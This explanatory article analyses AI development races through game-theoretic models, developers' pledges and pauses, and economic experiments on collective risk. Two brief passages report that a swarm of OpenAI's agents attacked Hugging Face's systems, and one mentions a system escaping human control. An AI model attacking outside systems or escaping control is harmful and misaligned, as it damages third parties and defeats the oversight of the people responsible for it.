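- **The cost of losing control** (*C*) falls on both countries. It is measured against the benefit of winning safely, so *C* = 5 means that a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good.
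- **Uncertainty** (σ) makes a lead in capability less decisive.

A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, while one that pauses and wins has no chance of it. Racing also makes a country more likely to win. Two equal countries each win half the time if they make the same choice, but if one races and the other pauses, the racer wins about 82% of the time when σ is 0.1.

The main difference from Tan's model is that a country that pauses still has an 18% chance of winning, so its restraint lowers the risk even when its rival races. The risk is 15% if both race and about 12.3% if only one does.

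Roussel and colleagues work out how large *C* has to be before a country prefers to pause. For equal countries with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, their formulas give two thresholds. Above 1.6, a country pauses if its rival does. Above 8.9, it pauses even if its rival races. Together with the capability gap, these thresholds produce four situations:

- **Preemption.** The cost is low and both countries race. Equal countries are in this situation when *C* is below 1.6.
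- **Trust.** The cost is between the two thresholds, so each country pauses only if it expects the other to. This is a stag hunt.
- **Safe harmony.** The cost is high enough for both countries to pause.
- **Subversion.** The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

Subversion requires unequal countries. Suppose the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both countries did the same thing, and *C* is 2. If the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%. The frontrunner accepts this because its pause cuts the total risk from 15% to 5.7%. The laggard races because it gains more from the extra chance of winning than it loses from the danger. This is not a coordination failure, since the laggard prefers this outcome to a mutual pause.

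With the same gap, the laggard would also pause if *C* were above about 3.6. The frontrunner would pause whatever the laggard did, so neither would have to trust the other. A clear lead can therefore make restraint easier than in a close race.

The thresholds depend heavily on how much a lead counts. For equal countries with *W* = 1, they are:

| Uncertainty (σ) | Chance that a pauser beats a racer | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
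|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | *C* above 2.2 | *C* above 53 |
| 0.1 | 18% | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| 0.2 | 32% | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |

As σ approaches zero, a country that pauses alone becomes certain to lose, and the last threshold rises without limit. At zero, pausing while a rival races achieves nothing, so no catastrophe is bad enough to make a country pause alone. This is Tan's cancellation, and his model is the extreme case of this one.

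Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But one country always wins in their formulas, so the model has no outcome in which nobody succeeds. Their version of "pausing" is also more optimistic than the word suggests, because when both countries pause, one of them still ends up with superintelligence and it is perfectly safe. If a pause left some danger behind, *C* would have to be higher before either country chose to pause.

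The 15% is a judgment based on surveys of AI researchers. In one, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Respondents to an earlier survey put the probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. Neither survey covered the risk from a country that races with ordinary safety precautions, which is the input the model requires.

This figure also determines how much speed a country gains by racing, because the model assumes that safety slows progress. Doubling it to 30% lowers the first threshold for equal countries from 1.6 to about 0.6, but raises the second from 8.9 to about 21. A mutual pause becomes more attractive when racing is more dangerous, but pausing alone becomes less so because the rival that keeps racing is even more likely to win.

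### Keeping pace with safety research

In both of these models, players choose once. Fudenberg and Koh, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed whenever they like and respond to each other. They wrote it after Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for AI companies to "pace the frontier", and they ask when firms that care only about profit would do so without being forced. The model works like this:

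1. Each firm advances at any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing).
2. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.
3. If the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold, there is no danger. Above it, both firms face a hazard like the one in *Racing to Ruin*, which never falls as the distance above the threshold grows.
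4. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

Pacing means advancing together at speed *g*, exactly on the threshold. In this model, a system above the threshold stays dangerous until safety research catches up, even after development stops.

The result depends on how the hazard compares with the growth that pacing gives up. Take α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, and suppose the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold:

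| Hazard per unit of time | Racing in equilibrium? | Pacing in equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 1 | No | Yes |

The lower cutoff is (1 − *g*)(α − β), the extra growth in profits when both firms race instead of pacing. If the danger costs less than this, the extra growth outweighs it. The upper cutoff is (1 − *g*)α, the growth a leader gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. It is larger because the leader loses the benefit of its own progress and still suffers from its rival's.

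The hazard depends only on the more advanced firm, so the leader can reduce it alone. If the leader is on the safety threshold and slows to *g*, nobody is in danger until its rival catches up. Above the upper cutoff, this safe interval is worth more than the lost growth, so endless racing is no longer an equilibrium.

Between the cutoffs, whether the leader holds back depends on how the rival will respond. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader has a small lead, the rival always races, and the hazard rises with distance, which makes it equivalent to a constant hazard of 0.9. The leader's payoff is 0.3396 if it slows down until the rival catches up and then races, and 0.3448 if it races at once. The difference is only about 1.5%, but it is enough to make the leader race. If the rival would also pace after catching up, the same slowdown could lead to permanent safety.

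A higher hazard therefore favors pacing in this model, and can rule out racing. Faster safety research helps too, because firms that pace give up less growth. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the cutoffs in the table to 0.1 and 0.2. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, even very fast safety research does not always eliminate the racing equilibrium.

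This does not directly refute Tan, because Fudenberg and Koh vary how likely a disaster is, while he varies how bad it is. They also let a leader create a safe interval by slowing down, whereas his players can only choose who deploys. But in both models, a player tied with a racing rival cannot make the world safer alone, because the rival pushes the technology forward anyway.

### When restraint is hard to see

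AI companies usually know more about their unreleased systems than their rivals do. Fudenberg and Koh model this by assuming that rivals see a new capability only when the firm deploys it, after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly starts racing can then build a lead before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead even if both race afterward.

Pacing fails at any lag when the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can survive any lag when it is above the upper one. Between the cutoffs, pacing can survive only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers in the table, the lag must be less than about 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6, and less than about 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9. Pacing can therefore survive a longer period of secret cheating when the danger is greater, because the cheater faces the danger too.

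Hidden progress also makes racing an equilibrium again at high hazards. If two equal firms each expect the other to race from the start, neither gains by slowing down, whatever the lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators inside AI companies could help by revealing progress before deployment.

Tan expects monitoring to have mixed effects. If it proves that a rival won't be able to deploy for a long time, the leader can stop worrying about coming second and weigh the disaster itself. But a laggard that sees its rival about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system first, so Tan would combine monitoring with prize-sharing.

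Even good monitoring may become less useful as a pause goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, because it gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas and these run out as the gap closes. That gives the leader 12 months to notice and respond to a secret advance.

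During a pause, however, both countries keep adding computing power. After 24 months, the follower could catch up in 5.7 months instead of 12. Deterring cheating therefore takes more and more monitoring, which eventually costs the countries more than cooperation is worth to them. In Gan's example, they reach this point after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring delays it to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost makes an agreement impossible from the start. The scenario is invented, and mutual racing is an equilibrium throughout, but the example shows why a treaty that works in its first year could fail in its third.

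### How much one player's restraint reduces the risk

Much of the dispute comes down to one quantity that an assessor can ask about directly. How much does this player's restraint reduce the total risk, given what its rival does? The models give very different answers, here in percentage points:

| Player that holds back | If the rival races | If the rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Either player in Tan's example | 0 | 20 |
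| One of two equal countries in Roussel's model | 2.7 | 12.3 |
| The frontrunner in the subversion example | 9.3 | 14.6 |
| The laggard in the subversion example | 0.4 | 5.7 |

A player does better by holding back when

reduction in risk × size of the loss > what the player gives up by holding back

A large enough shared loss makes pausing worthwhile as long as pausing reduces the risk of catastrophe at all; no loss is large enough if the reduction is zero. For example, in the model by Roussel and colleagues, one of two equal countries gives up about 0.243 by pausing while its rival races, and reduces the risk by 2.74 percentage points. Pausing alone is therefore worthwhile only if the loss exceeds 0.243 / 0.0274, or about 8.9. The left-hand column of the table applies to a rival that is certain to race, and the right-hand column to one that would stop if asked.

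In Gan's scenario, some safety rules lower the risk from the leader's own systems but raise the risk to the world, because they slow the leader late in development, when the follower can catch up at a dangerous stage. An assessor who looked only at the leader's laboratories would wrongly conclude that the rules had worked.

Tan also describes a player that believes its own AI would be safer than its rival's. If it puts its own chance of success at 80% and the rival's at 70%, it thinks letting the rival go first adds ten percentage points to the risk. A larger disaster then gives it a stronger reason to race. With *D* at 100, it would deploy even if AGI were worthless, just to keep the rival from deploying. If the percentages were reversed, a larger disaster would give it a stronger reason to hold back.

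Tan says that Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have all justified their companies' part in the race in roughly this way. At most one of them can be right that his company is the safest, so their confidence is poor evidence of how much risk any one of them would add by stopping.

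## Finding out what the players believe about the risk

Players act on the payoffs they believe they face, which may be very different from the real ones. If two developers race because both underestimate the danger, an analyst who fills in the payoff table with the true risk will see that they are heading for disaster but may misunderstand why.

Take the earlier model in which two players decide whether to build superintelligence, and the first to succeed either controls it or destroys everyone. Let winning be worth 1, losing to a rival 0 and doom −9. How a player sees the game then depends on its own estimate of the risk:

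| Estimated chance of doom | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 0 | 0.49 | −0.01 | Deadlock |
| 8% | 0.20 | 0 | −0.26 | −0.72 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | −1.00 | 0 | −1.40 | −1.80 | Stag hunt |

Suppose both developers put the risk at 0.1% and it is really 20%. Each expects to gain 0.49 from an open race but will lose 1.40 on average. Given their beliefs, they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. Both prefer the race to mutual restraint, so they would turn down even a perfectly enforceable treaty. They have misjudged the risk, and they need better evidence about it before they will want an agreement. If they came to accept the 20% figure, they would be in a stag hunt, and each would also need assurance that the other would show restraint.

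A developer can face a prisoner's dilemma even if its risk estimate is low. If losing the race is worth −2 instead of 0, a developer that puts the risk at 0.1% expects −0.51 from an open race and would rather both held back. It wants a treaty mainly because it is afraid of losing, even though it thinks AI is almost perfectly safe.

### Players in different games at once

Two developers in the same race can face different games if they disagree about the risk. Suppose a confident developer puts the risk at 0.1% and a cautious one puts it at 20%, with losing again worth 0. The confident developer is in deadlock and races whatever its rival does. The cautious developer is in a stag hunt, but it races too because it would lose 1.80 by letting its rival win and only 1.40 by racing. Monitoring would only confirm its fear that the rival will race. To prevent the race, it has to change its rival's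 mind about the risk or offer something in return for restraint.

If the confident developer's estimate is 8%, both developers prefer mutual restraint and the race is a coordination failure. An agreement only has to assure the cautious developer that its rival will hold back. The confident developer would gain 0.20 by racing alone, so the agreement must also penalize it by more than that for racing.

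Developers can also be wrong about each other. A developer that puts the risk at 20% does better by holding back if its rival is more than 29% likely to do the same. Suppose both developers privately put the risk at 20%, but each thinks there is an 80% chance that the other considers it tiny. Each then sees at most a 20% chance that the other will hold back, so both race. To avoid this, each would only have to convince the other that it puts the risk at 20%.

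### The unilateralist's curse

Even developers who want the same thing can cause a disaster if each judges the risk separately. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider agents who care only about the common good, each of whom can take an action that affects all the others. They show that if each agent acts on its own judgment, the action happens more often than it should, an effect they call the unilateralist's curse.

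Suppose five laboratories have similar AI models, all too dangerous to release. Each must decide whether to publish its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the weights can run the model and try to remove its safeguards, and once people have copied the weights, nobody can recall them. Each laboratory wants what is best for humanity but has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that release is safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one releases its model. With ten laboratories, that chance would be 65%.

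The laboratory most optimistic about the risk decides for everyone. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where everyone else thought the item was worth less than the winning bidder did, which suggests the winner may have paid too much.

A laboratory can protect itself by treating the others' restraint as evidence of danger. Suppose it starts out undecided and knows that every laboratory is right 90% of the time, whether release is safe or dangerous. Its own tests suggest that release is safe, but the other four have concluded the opposite. The odds are then 729 to 1 that release is dangerous. This inference is weaker if the others held back for commercial reasons or all relied on the same faulty test.

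Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage agents from acting alone. If the five laboratories decided by majority vote, a dangerous model would be released only if at least three of them were wrong, and the chance of that release would fall from 41% to 0.9%. Giving each laboratory a veto would lower the chance further but could also block safe models. If each laboratory had a 10% chance of wrongly thinking a safe model dangerous, there would be a 41% chance that at least one blocked it.

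*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to the principle and quotes the people who proposed it, who concede that historical experience does not support it. This is a reasonable objection to applying the principle everywhere. But history is a poor guide to actions that could end humanity, because if a lone actor had already taken one that did, we would not be here to study it.

The dangerous release is a coordination failure in the broad sense, because all five laboratories would have preferred to decide together. It is not a prisoner's dilemma, because none of them gains by releasing a dangerous model. Comparing their test results would help them more than penalties or promises would.

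### What statements and pauses can reveal

We can't observe a developer's payoffs directly, but its words and actions can rule out some games:

| What the player does | What it suggests | Games that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers that everyone hold back rather than that everyone race | R > P | All except deadlock |
| Holds back when its rival does | R > T | Stag hunt, harmony |
| Races when its rival does | P > S | Prisoner's dilemma, deadlock, stag hunt |
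| Holds back while its rival races | S > P | Chicken, harmony |

A developer that is racing now but offers to stop if its rivals do seems to have both P > S and R > T, which makes the game a stag hunt. But the offer alone is weak evidence. Each player gains if its rival holds back, so a developer in a prisoner's dilemma has a reason to make the same offer and then break it. A pause that requires the developer to give something up is better evidence.

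Stated probabilities are only a limited guide to what the players believe. Amodei and Musk, who heads the AI company xAI, have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. In the table of estimates above, 10% is the point at which the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. We would also need to know how bad each man thinks a catastrophe would be for him, and whether he means the risk from his own company's systems or from everyone's.

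### Offers to slow down if others do

At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis to imagine that all the other big AI companies were willing to pause so that regulation and society could catch up. According to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), he answered "I think so" and then described an old dream that developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI approached. Before the meeting, he had told Semafor that slower progress "may be a good thing". The quote appeared in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, an article about how parts shortages were holding the industry back.

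Amodei said of a mutual slowdown, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." Fudenberg and Koh take the two men's answers to suggest that each firm wants to slow down, but only if its rivals do. Amodei's words show at most that he prefers a mutual slowdown to a mutual race (R > P), which is also true of players in a prisoner's dilemma, and what is better for the world may not be better for Anthropic. His worry that an agreement would be hard to enforce also fits a prisoner's dilemma, although someone in a stag hunt who distrusts the other players might have the same worry.

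Hassabis's answer is closer to R > T, because Chang asked what he would do if his rivals had already agreed to pause. But the situation was hypothetical, and his answer didn't commit Google DeepMind to anything.

Anthropic has also made a conditional pledge. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* says the company's first slowdown pledge applied only if every rival did the same. Its author had dismissed the pledge in June as a promise Anthropic would never have to keep, since some rival would always refuse. His objection has some force, because even if each of five rivals were independently 80% likely to join, all five would do so only 33% of the time. A pledge like this fits a stag hunt, but a company that wanted to look responsible without slowing down could make the same one.

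### The September essay and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had become more worried for two reasons. AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. He also thought a slowdown would now achieve more. Slowing down made little sense in 2023, he wrote, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals we intend. The greater danger and the greater benefit of slowing down, as he describes them, each make restraint more attractive.

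His plan has three steps. In the first, outside evaluators get the same access as employees and check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The third is coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself to the first step whatever its rivals did, but the other two need partners. This is consistent with Anthropic being in a harmony game with its rivals over evaluators and in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma over speed.

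The replies were friendly, but their writers committed to different things. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Altman, the head of OpenAI, as writing that "we need to pace the frontier". He also promised to let in outside evaluators. Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that this endorses no specific policy.

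Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* adds that Musk later called a slowdown in research unlikely and suggested that companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead. This is a much weaker form of restraint than Amodei's, because it would make AI harder for customers to misuse but would do nothing about a system that escapes human control inside the company.

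The promises about evaluators are the most informative part of this exchange. Evaluators could tell each company whether the others were keeping to a slowdown, which players in a stag hunt don't know. In a single round of a prisoner's dilemma, a company would race even if it knew what its rivals were doing. But evaluators cost far less than a slowdown and may please regulators and customers, so a company might welcome them whichever of these games it is in.

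More than 1,300 computer scientists signed the "Pacing the Frontier" open letter, which, according to Fudenberg and Koh, urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. The request for tools suggests that the signers saw verification as an obstacle, as it would be in a stag hunt. But they do not decide how fast companies or countries develop AI, and they gave up little by signing.

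By November, Amodei was asking for legislation. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that he thinks only a law can ensure widespread compliance. His view suggests a prisoner's dilemma, in which somebody has to change the payoffs, but it also fits a stag hunt, which a law could solve by assuring each company that the others would comply.

### What the pauses cost

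OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026. If its rivals kept training during the pause, OpenAI apparently had S > P for a pause of that length.

OpenAI had other reasons to be careful, though. Its agents had already attacked another company's systems, and further attacks could have led to lawsuits, government investigations and lost customers. A developer could pause for these reasons without believing that AI might destroy humanity.

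OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, proposes a starting point for shared safety standards. In a stag hunt, such standards would help each company know what to expect of the others, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma could propose them too. OpenAI also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI, so it would probably refuse a complete stop even if its rivals agreed to one.

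Anthropic announced its own delay on the same day, putting off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, a six-week delay would use up almost half of it.

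The actual cost may be lower because smaller research projects continued. Anthropic also began a trial in which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research aimed at making later models more capable. The wait doesn't apply to safety research.

We can infer something about a developer's beliefs when it accepts a costly pause. Suppose a delay would cost a company 1 unit of profit and a catastrophe would cost it 200. If the company delays and has no other reason to wait, it must think that the delay lowers the risk by more than 0.5 percentage points. If the delay also brings benefits worth 0.6, that threshold falls to 0.2 points. If those benefits exceed 1, the delay is no evidence that the company fears a catastrophe.

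Anthropic's delay had several possible benefits of this kind:

- **Protection from theft.** Stolen weights would help Anthropic's competitors, so a purely commercial company would also want to protect them.
- **Recruitment.** Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that many people join Anthropic because of its safety practices, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down.
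- **Publicity.** Anthropic had listed its shares on November 19, after raising $81.3 billion. Tech Trenches notes that they rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, although index funds also had to buy them that day.
- **Legal protection.** Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, and a company that expects to be liable has a reason to take more of it.

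Outsiders cannot check the delay, because Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one. But Tech Trenches, a hostile critic, found that Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying a model by more than a month. Because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, the critic believes the company did postpone something. He objects that Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends, and that it released new models ten days before its shares began trading.

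A six-week delay is also not evidence that Anthropic would stop. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". "Infeasible" suggests that others would not join, and "undesirable" that he would not want a complete stop even if they did. That would put him in deadlock over stopping but not over slowing down. He cites AI's benefits, the danger that authoritarian states would build it first, and his belief that it can be made safe. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this, so his choice depends on a judgment about the technology as well as on his rivals.

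Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes this position because he wants more caution. Amodei hopes that a successful Anthropic will pull other companies toward better safety practices. Mowshowitz replies that it also pulls them toward superintelligence, and he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low. If he is right, a small act of restraint by a leading developer could come with a larger push toward superintelligence.

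It is too early to know whether rivals will respond to the delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) contrasts the delay with Google's release of four frontier models between mid-October and November 18. But Google released all four before Amodei's announcement, so the releases can't show how Google reacted to it. A change in Google's plans for training its next models would be better evidence.

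### The American and Chinese governments

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins". This fits deadlock if Trump thinks the danger is small, or a prisoner's dilemma if he would accept mutual restraint but does not expect to get it. He may simply have been speaking to voters, or refusing early to get better terms later.

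The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. A newspaper article is weak evidence of what China's leaders want, but the complaint has some basis, because Amodei also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. For China, slowing down under those conditions might be closer to losing the race (S) than to mutual restraint (R). China could therefore reject Amodei's plan and still prefer an equal slowdown to a race.

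The US and Chinese governments have agreed on a smaller measure, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. In a note to his November essay, Amodei welcomed the White House's steps to set it up. Governments that saw no shared danger would have little use for a hotline. But it doesn't slow either country down, so they might want one even in deadlock.

### Whether a slowdown protects the leaders

Some critics think AI companies want a slowdown because it would keep them ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower pace. Karpf asks why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who warns that companies with large legal teams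 would write the rules and shut out everyone behind them.

A leading company can want a slowdown without fearing AI at all. Suppose AI is perfectly safe and the leader earns 6 a year while it stays ahead. If racing gives a rival a one-in-three chance of overtaking it and cutting its earnings to 3, the leader expects to earn 5 a year by racing and 6 if everyone freezes development, so it prefers the freeze. Its rivals might prefer to race, in which case the leader's call for cooperation would be an attempt to keep its lead.

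The details of Amodei's proposals weaken this criticism but do not refute it. The proposals cover only companies whose AI is at or near the frontier (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026), so most start-ups would be exempt until they had nearly caught up. Companies would also have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. This might slow the leaders most, because they have the best models for such research.

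Anthropic has also given up some of its lead, if Amodei's account is accurate. Tech Trenches quotes him as saying that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk" of its lead of several months by holding back a model called Mythos from February to June. A company that cared only about staying ahead would have had little reason to delay the release, unless the model was not ready to sell or seemed likely to lead to lawsuits.

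The clearest way to tell fear of AI from fear of competitors would be to ask a leading company to accept a slowdown that let its rivals catch up. Amodei has not offered to accept one. In his September essay, he argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without them losing their commercial advantage or the United States losing its lead.

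## What experiments show about shared catastrophes and races

Nobody can observe a real AI developer's payoffs, but researchers can set the payoffs in an experiment and check whether people behave as the theory predicts. Some of the closest tests of a shared catastrophe come from climate change research, in which groups play for money and must make sacrifices to avoid a loss to every member.

### Paying to prevent a shared loss

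Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, ran the original version. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that repeated part of it, gives the rules:

1. Six people start with €40 each.
2. In each of ten rounds, each person puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund.
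3. If the fund reaches €120, it pays for a newspaper advertisement about climate change, and everyone keeps the money they have left.
4. If it falls short, they lose what they have left with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the version.

A fair share of the target is €20, which leaves each person with €20. If nobody pays, each person keeps an average of €36 when the risk is 10%, €20 when it is 50% and €4 when it is 90%. The risk therefore changes the game, from deadlock at 10%, where the players do better if nobody pays, to a stag hunt at 90%. In the stag hunt, someone who pays nothing while the other five pay their full share can expect only €4, but there is no point in paying if the others don't, because nobody can reach the target alone.

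Most groups missed the target, and even when the risk of loss was 90%, only about half reached it. The prospect of a large shared loss made cooperation possible but not reliable, as we would expect in a game with two equilibria.

Communication can help groups reach a better outcome. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a similar experiment in which groups did better when members could tell each other how they felt about their prospects. Communicating made no difference to players who were determined to let others pay.

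### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to raise. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when people don't know the amount. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, in 40 groups of ten.

Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the other ten €1 each. Every chip also paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither the target nor the pledges were binding.

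If everyone buys 15 chips, each student ends up with €12.50, not counting a separate payment of €20. If nobody buys any, each ends up with −€4. If one student buys none while the other nine buy 15 each, the group falls short and that student gets €2.75. This is again a stag hunt, because nobody gains by cheating and cooperation needs no outside enforcement once everyone expects it.

In the other versions, after the students had bought their chips, a computerized wheel chose the size of the loss (between €10 and €20), the number of chips needed (between 100 and 200), or both.

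| What the students did not know | Groups that avoided the loss | Average number of chips bought |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| The size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| The number of chips needed | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 80 |

When the students knew the threshold, 98% of them bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When only the threshold was uncertain, they pledged slightly more on average (15.8 chips instead of 14.7) but bought 7.7, and 82% broke their pledges. The pledges were useful only when people already had a reason to keep them, so this is also grounds for caution about AI companies' promises to slow down.

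This happens because a single chip matters much less when the threshold is uncertain. If a group has exactly the 150 chips it needs, taking one away costs every member €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip in that range lowers the probability of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each member. Every chip also pays each member €0.05, so the buyer spends €1 to get back €0.20, while the ten members together get €2. Everyone would like the whole group to buy, but nobody wants to buy a €1 chip, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

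### How much uncertainty is too much

This reasoning gives a precise prediction. If the range of possible thresholds is *w* chips wide and the loss is *X*, an expensive chip is worth buying when

*X*/*w* + 0.05 > 1

With a loss of €15, cooperation can enforce itself only if the range is narrower than about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this by adding three narrower ranges, with 100 new students for each. The first and last rows below come from the earlier experiment:

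| Possible thresholds | Value of an expensive chip to its buyer | Average number of chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Up to €15.05 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 154 | 4 of 10 for certain; the other 6 had a chance of 30% to 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 117 | None |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 113 | None |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 77 | None; one had a 7% chance |

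The results changed sharply between the second and third rows, where the theory predicts the dividing line. The theory was less accurate about how much people would give. It predicts that nobody beyond the line will buy any chips, but many students bought the ten cheap ones, and some bought more.

### An unknown danger level in AI

Nobody knows which level of AI capability would be dangerous. If developers knew that one particular step would cause a catastrophe, each would have a strong reason not to take it. But if the danger might begin anywhere along a long stretch of progress, each step adds only a little risk, and a developer may gain more from taking it than it loses through its share of that risk.

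Better safety tests could narrow the range, but this might not be enough. When the range shrank from 100 chips to 20, the students bought about 50% more chips, but every group still suffered the loss. Barrett and Dannenberg likewise say that early warnings of climate tipping points may reduce the uncertainty too little or come too late. They recommend changing the payoffs instead. One of their examples is the Montreal Protocol, an ozone treaty that restricts trade with countries that do not take part.

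An uncertain threshold does not always produce a prisoner's dilemma. By the same formula, students facing a range of 100 to 200 would have had reason to buy the expensive chips if the loss had been more than €95 instead of €15. This agrees with the theoretical result that a large enough shared loss makes restraint worthwhile if restraint reduces the risk at all. Human extinction would be a far greater loss than any in these experiments, so a developer that took the danger seriously might hold back even if it knew only roughly where the danger began.

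The students succeeded without knowing the size of the loss, but they knew it would be at least €10, and anything above €5.25 was enough to make cooperation self-enforcing. AI developers disagree about whether there will be a catastrophe at all, so the students' success is less reassuring about AI than it looks.

The chip game also differs from AI development because the students' purchases add up. If one student bought too few chips, another could buy more. But one developer's restraint may not make up for another's recklessness if a single dangerous system is enough to cause a catastrophe. Even in the chip game, both groups that failed with a known threshold did so because one member bought far fewer chips than promised.

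### An AI race with a private setback

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied a race directly. Han had earlier co-written *To regulate or not*, and the experiment uses a similar game. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each person played a company racing against one other:

1. In every round, both choose Safe, which moves them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moves them 1.5 steps and pays more at once.
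2. The race lasts at least five rounds. After that, it has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average.
3. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2. If they are level, they share the prize.
4. The winner may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

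The loser never suffers a setback, and the winner's setback does not hurt the loser. The experiment therefore does not test a shared catastrophe.

We can still identify the game. Suppose that each player chooses once between always playing Safe and always playing Unsafe. In points, the average payoffs are:

| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game | Unsafe choices after round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
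| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | 64% |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 56% |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 56% |

People did not play more safely at 90% than at 60%, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting data that they would. People chose Unsafe somewhat more often at 10%, a version the researchers added later. Willingness to take risks, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict how people played the race.

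The table leaves out a temptation in the race that may help explain why people took so many risks even at 90%. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe just once wins the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback. That is worth about 99 points, compared with 59 for always playing Safe, but the opponent may notice and respond.

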